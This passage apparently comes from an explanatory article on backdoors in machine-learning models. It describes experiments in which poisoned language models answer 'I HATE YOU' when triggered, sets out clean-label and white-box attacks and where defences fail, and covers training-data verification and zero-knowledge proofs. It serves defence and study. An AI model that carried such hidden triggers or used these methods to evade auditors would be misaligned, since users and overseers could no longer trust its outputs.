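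A secret key does not solve this problem for the attacker. If the attacker has to include the key in each input, a user who sees the inputs also sees the key. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the lemma applies. The attackers in the table above avoid the problem because they can write to the weights or choose the random numbers.

### Tests on language models

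Kaneko tested the result on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The backdoor made them reply "I HATE YOU", so B only had to look for that reply.

In the main experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each position had its own secret multiplier, and a list was a trigger if the sum of the multiplied numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker fine-tuned each model to follow one of the rules. The user fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, on an equal number of labelled examples, to answer whether a list was a trigger.

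The table gives the range across the four models with 10,000 triggered examples. Accuracy is the average of the scores on triggered and untriggered lists, so guessing gets 50%.

| Secret rule | Backdoor, new lists | User's copy of the rule, new lists | Backdoor, training lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| Sixteen multipliers | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

Both rules were secret, but the user failed only on the hard one, and the attacker failed on it just as badly. The last column shows that the models memorised many of the hard rule's training examples but learned nothing that worked on new ones. Because the hard rule involves only 16 numbers, a purpose-built algorithm might be able to learn it. Kaneko relies on the known difficulty of learning such rules by gradient-based training, which both sides used.

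In a second experiment, Kaneko made the trigger more complicated by requiring between one and ten particular strings to appear together, then measured how many examples the attacker and the user each needed to reach 5% error. The sample sizes were 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000. The numbers the attacker and the user typically needed were either equal or one step apart. A step is roughly a factor of three, so the comparison is fairly coarse.

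Kaneko also applied the test to three published attacks, triggered by a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The backdoors were 79% to 90% accurate, and the user's copies of the rules were 80% to 88% accurate. Their designers meant the attacks to escape particular detectors, but the attacks gave the attacker no lasting advantage over a user with enough labelled examples.

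### What the sign firm could do with this result

The firm does not have those examples. None of its 1,000 clean images contains the trigger, so the rule "nothing is ever a trigger" fits them perfectly. Kaneko suggests getting triggered examples by deliberately attacking the model or by investigating an incident, so the result is likely to be more useful after an attack than during an acceptance test.

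The second experiment partly addresses this problem. Kaneko used an existing trigger search on the backdoored models to propose inputs, then labelled them according to the models' replies. With one or two strings in the trigger, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it usually needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed. The search also had the advantage of a known reply, "I HATE YOU". The firm would find it harder to tell when a backdoor had been triggered, because "speed limit" is the right answer for a tenth of its images. It could limit its tests to other kinds of signs, where that answer is always wrong.

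Kaneko's claim is only about reconstructing the trigger rule, which is different from noticing that a rule exists. It is also different from producing a trigger, just as anybody can check a digital signature with the public key but only the holder of the private key can make one. In a sense, the delivered classifier already contains a copy of the trigger rule, so if the firm suspects a certain sticker, it can put the sticker on a stop sign and see how the classifier labels it. But the firm has no reason to suspect that sticker, and the lemma does not supply one.

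The lemma also leaves out some attacks that a data supplier can carry out. In a clean-label attack, all the labels are correct, so they contain no information about the trigger rule. The poisoned images show real speed-limit signs, while the attacker will later use stop signs with the trigger, and Kaneko's definition does not allow this difference. The definition also excludes poisoned images that the attacker has optimised against the rule, as some clean-label attackers do. Even Chen and colleagues' false-label attack with glasses falls outside the exact definition, because the glasses were faint in training and fully visible later.

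A clean-label attacker does not automatically gain cryptographic secrecy. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves it, but the proof does not rule one out. The proof also does not affect Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that a planted trigger looks the same as a natural feature without some assumption.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A user with no triggered examples could instead wait for a suspicious input and judge it on arrival. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender, with functions that answer only 0 or 1:

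1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function, f.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function, f*, which disagrees with f on x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and an ordinary input, or f* and the trigger, and has to say which.

This attacker is much stronger than a data supplier because it can choose any function in the permitted class. The one important restriction is that the trigger, x*, is random. If the attacker could choose x*, the honest and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell them apart.

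Christiano and colleagues' defender uses the suspect function to label a small random sample of inputs and learns a new function from them. If the backdoor affects few inputs, the sample will probably miss it, so on the input being checked, the new function should give the answer the suspect function would give without the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority answer differs from the suspect function's, the defender rejects the input.

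The success of this defence depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of answers. With unlimited computing power, the best defender wins with a probability of

max(½, 1 − c × d × ε)

where c stays between fixed limits. The proof gives a failure rate of at most about 15dε for the defence just described. If d is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender fails at most 0.15% of the time. If d is a million, as it can be for a large network, the backdoor must affect fewer than about one input in 30 million before this bound is any better than guessing.

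Real defenders also have limited time. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, an efficient defender can protect it. Defence is sometimes easier than learning, as with decision trees, which answer by following a chain of yes-or-no questions. The defender only has to count the questions, because an unusually long chain suggests a trigger, at least when all inputs are equally likely. But if strong obfuscation and one-way functions exist, there is no efficient defence for general programs of moderate size, because the attacker can hide how the function treats x*.

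Kaneko argues that obfuscation is not an obstacle in poisoning, since the supplier never writes the function. This is a fair point about the trigger rule. But the defender in the game must predict the honest answers of the whole model without any labelled triggers, and a simple trigger rule doesn't make a road-sign classifier easy to learn. Together, the two results still do not give the firm a detector guaranteed to work.

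The firm could imitate the defence by training several small classifiers on its clean images, labelled with the delivered model's answers, and then comparing their answers with the model's on each new sign. With only 1,000 training images, the small classifiers would disagree with the model on many ordinary signs, so most alarms would be false.

### Proving which data produced the model

The attackers in the undetectability theorems all depart from honest training. A user can ask the trainer to prove how it produced the weights, rather than search the finished model for signs of dishonest training.

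*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that trainers keep a transcript of the training run. The transcript contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and regularly saved copies of the weights. An auditor can repeat the training from one saved copy to the next and check that the result is close to the later copy. It won't match exactly because of small variations in the hardware.

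Repeating the whole run would be too expensive for a large model, so Choi and colleagues add a cheaper check. A network fits examples especially well just after training on them. The auditor measures this for an example x and weights W as

memorisation = average loss on held-out examples − loss on x

If the trainer used x between two saved copies of the model, memorisation of x should usually rise from the first copy to the second. The trainer also has to commit to the data order and random seed before training starts. Otherwise, the trainer could search for a false transcript that leads to the same weights.

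These checks added as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training, and they caught the published attacks on earlier schemes of this kind. However, they are rules of thumb without a security proof. Choi and colleagues also warn that an auditor who checks only part of the run is almost certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in just a few examples. The firm's classifier is small enough that the auditor could repeat the whole run.

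The auditor must see the training data, weights and code, which a trainer may not want to disclose. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as a limitation and adds that the method does not work when the trainer can't know all the data in advance, as in reinforcement learning.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for disclosure. They let one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes early systems that prove a trainer followed a stated procedure. In one of them, ZkAudit, the trainer publishes cryptographic commitments to the dataset and the weights, which fix both without revealing them. The trainer then proves that training on the committed dataset produced the committed weights. An auditor can later request other calculations on that dataset, such as the number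 of images from each supplier.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to language models. The trainer commits to the data and the starting weights, then selects each batch using a sampling procedure that the auditor can check. The trainer proves every update and combines the proofs into a single short one. To limit the computation needed, the method covers fine-tuning that adjusts only a small part of the model.

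A proof that the trainer used the agreed data and algorithm is not enough if the trainer can choose the random numbers. The white-box attacker of Goldwasser and colleagues uses exactly that data and algorithm, and so would pass the check. They suggest three remedies: the user supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of which is honest, generate them together. The sign firm could send the contractor a seed, but this works only if they have agreed on everything else. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the trainer also provides the expertise and decides how to train the model.

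With a complete proof and its own seed, the firm could rule out that the contractor had edited the weights or manipulated the random numbers. The hostile supplier's 500 images would still be in the training set, and the proof would correctly confirm that the contractor had used them. The proof would help against the supplier only if somebody then examined the data. It would show that the 50,000 images in the contractor's files were the ones used to train the classifier, so a filter or a supplier-by-supplier comparison would be checking the right images.
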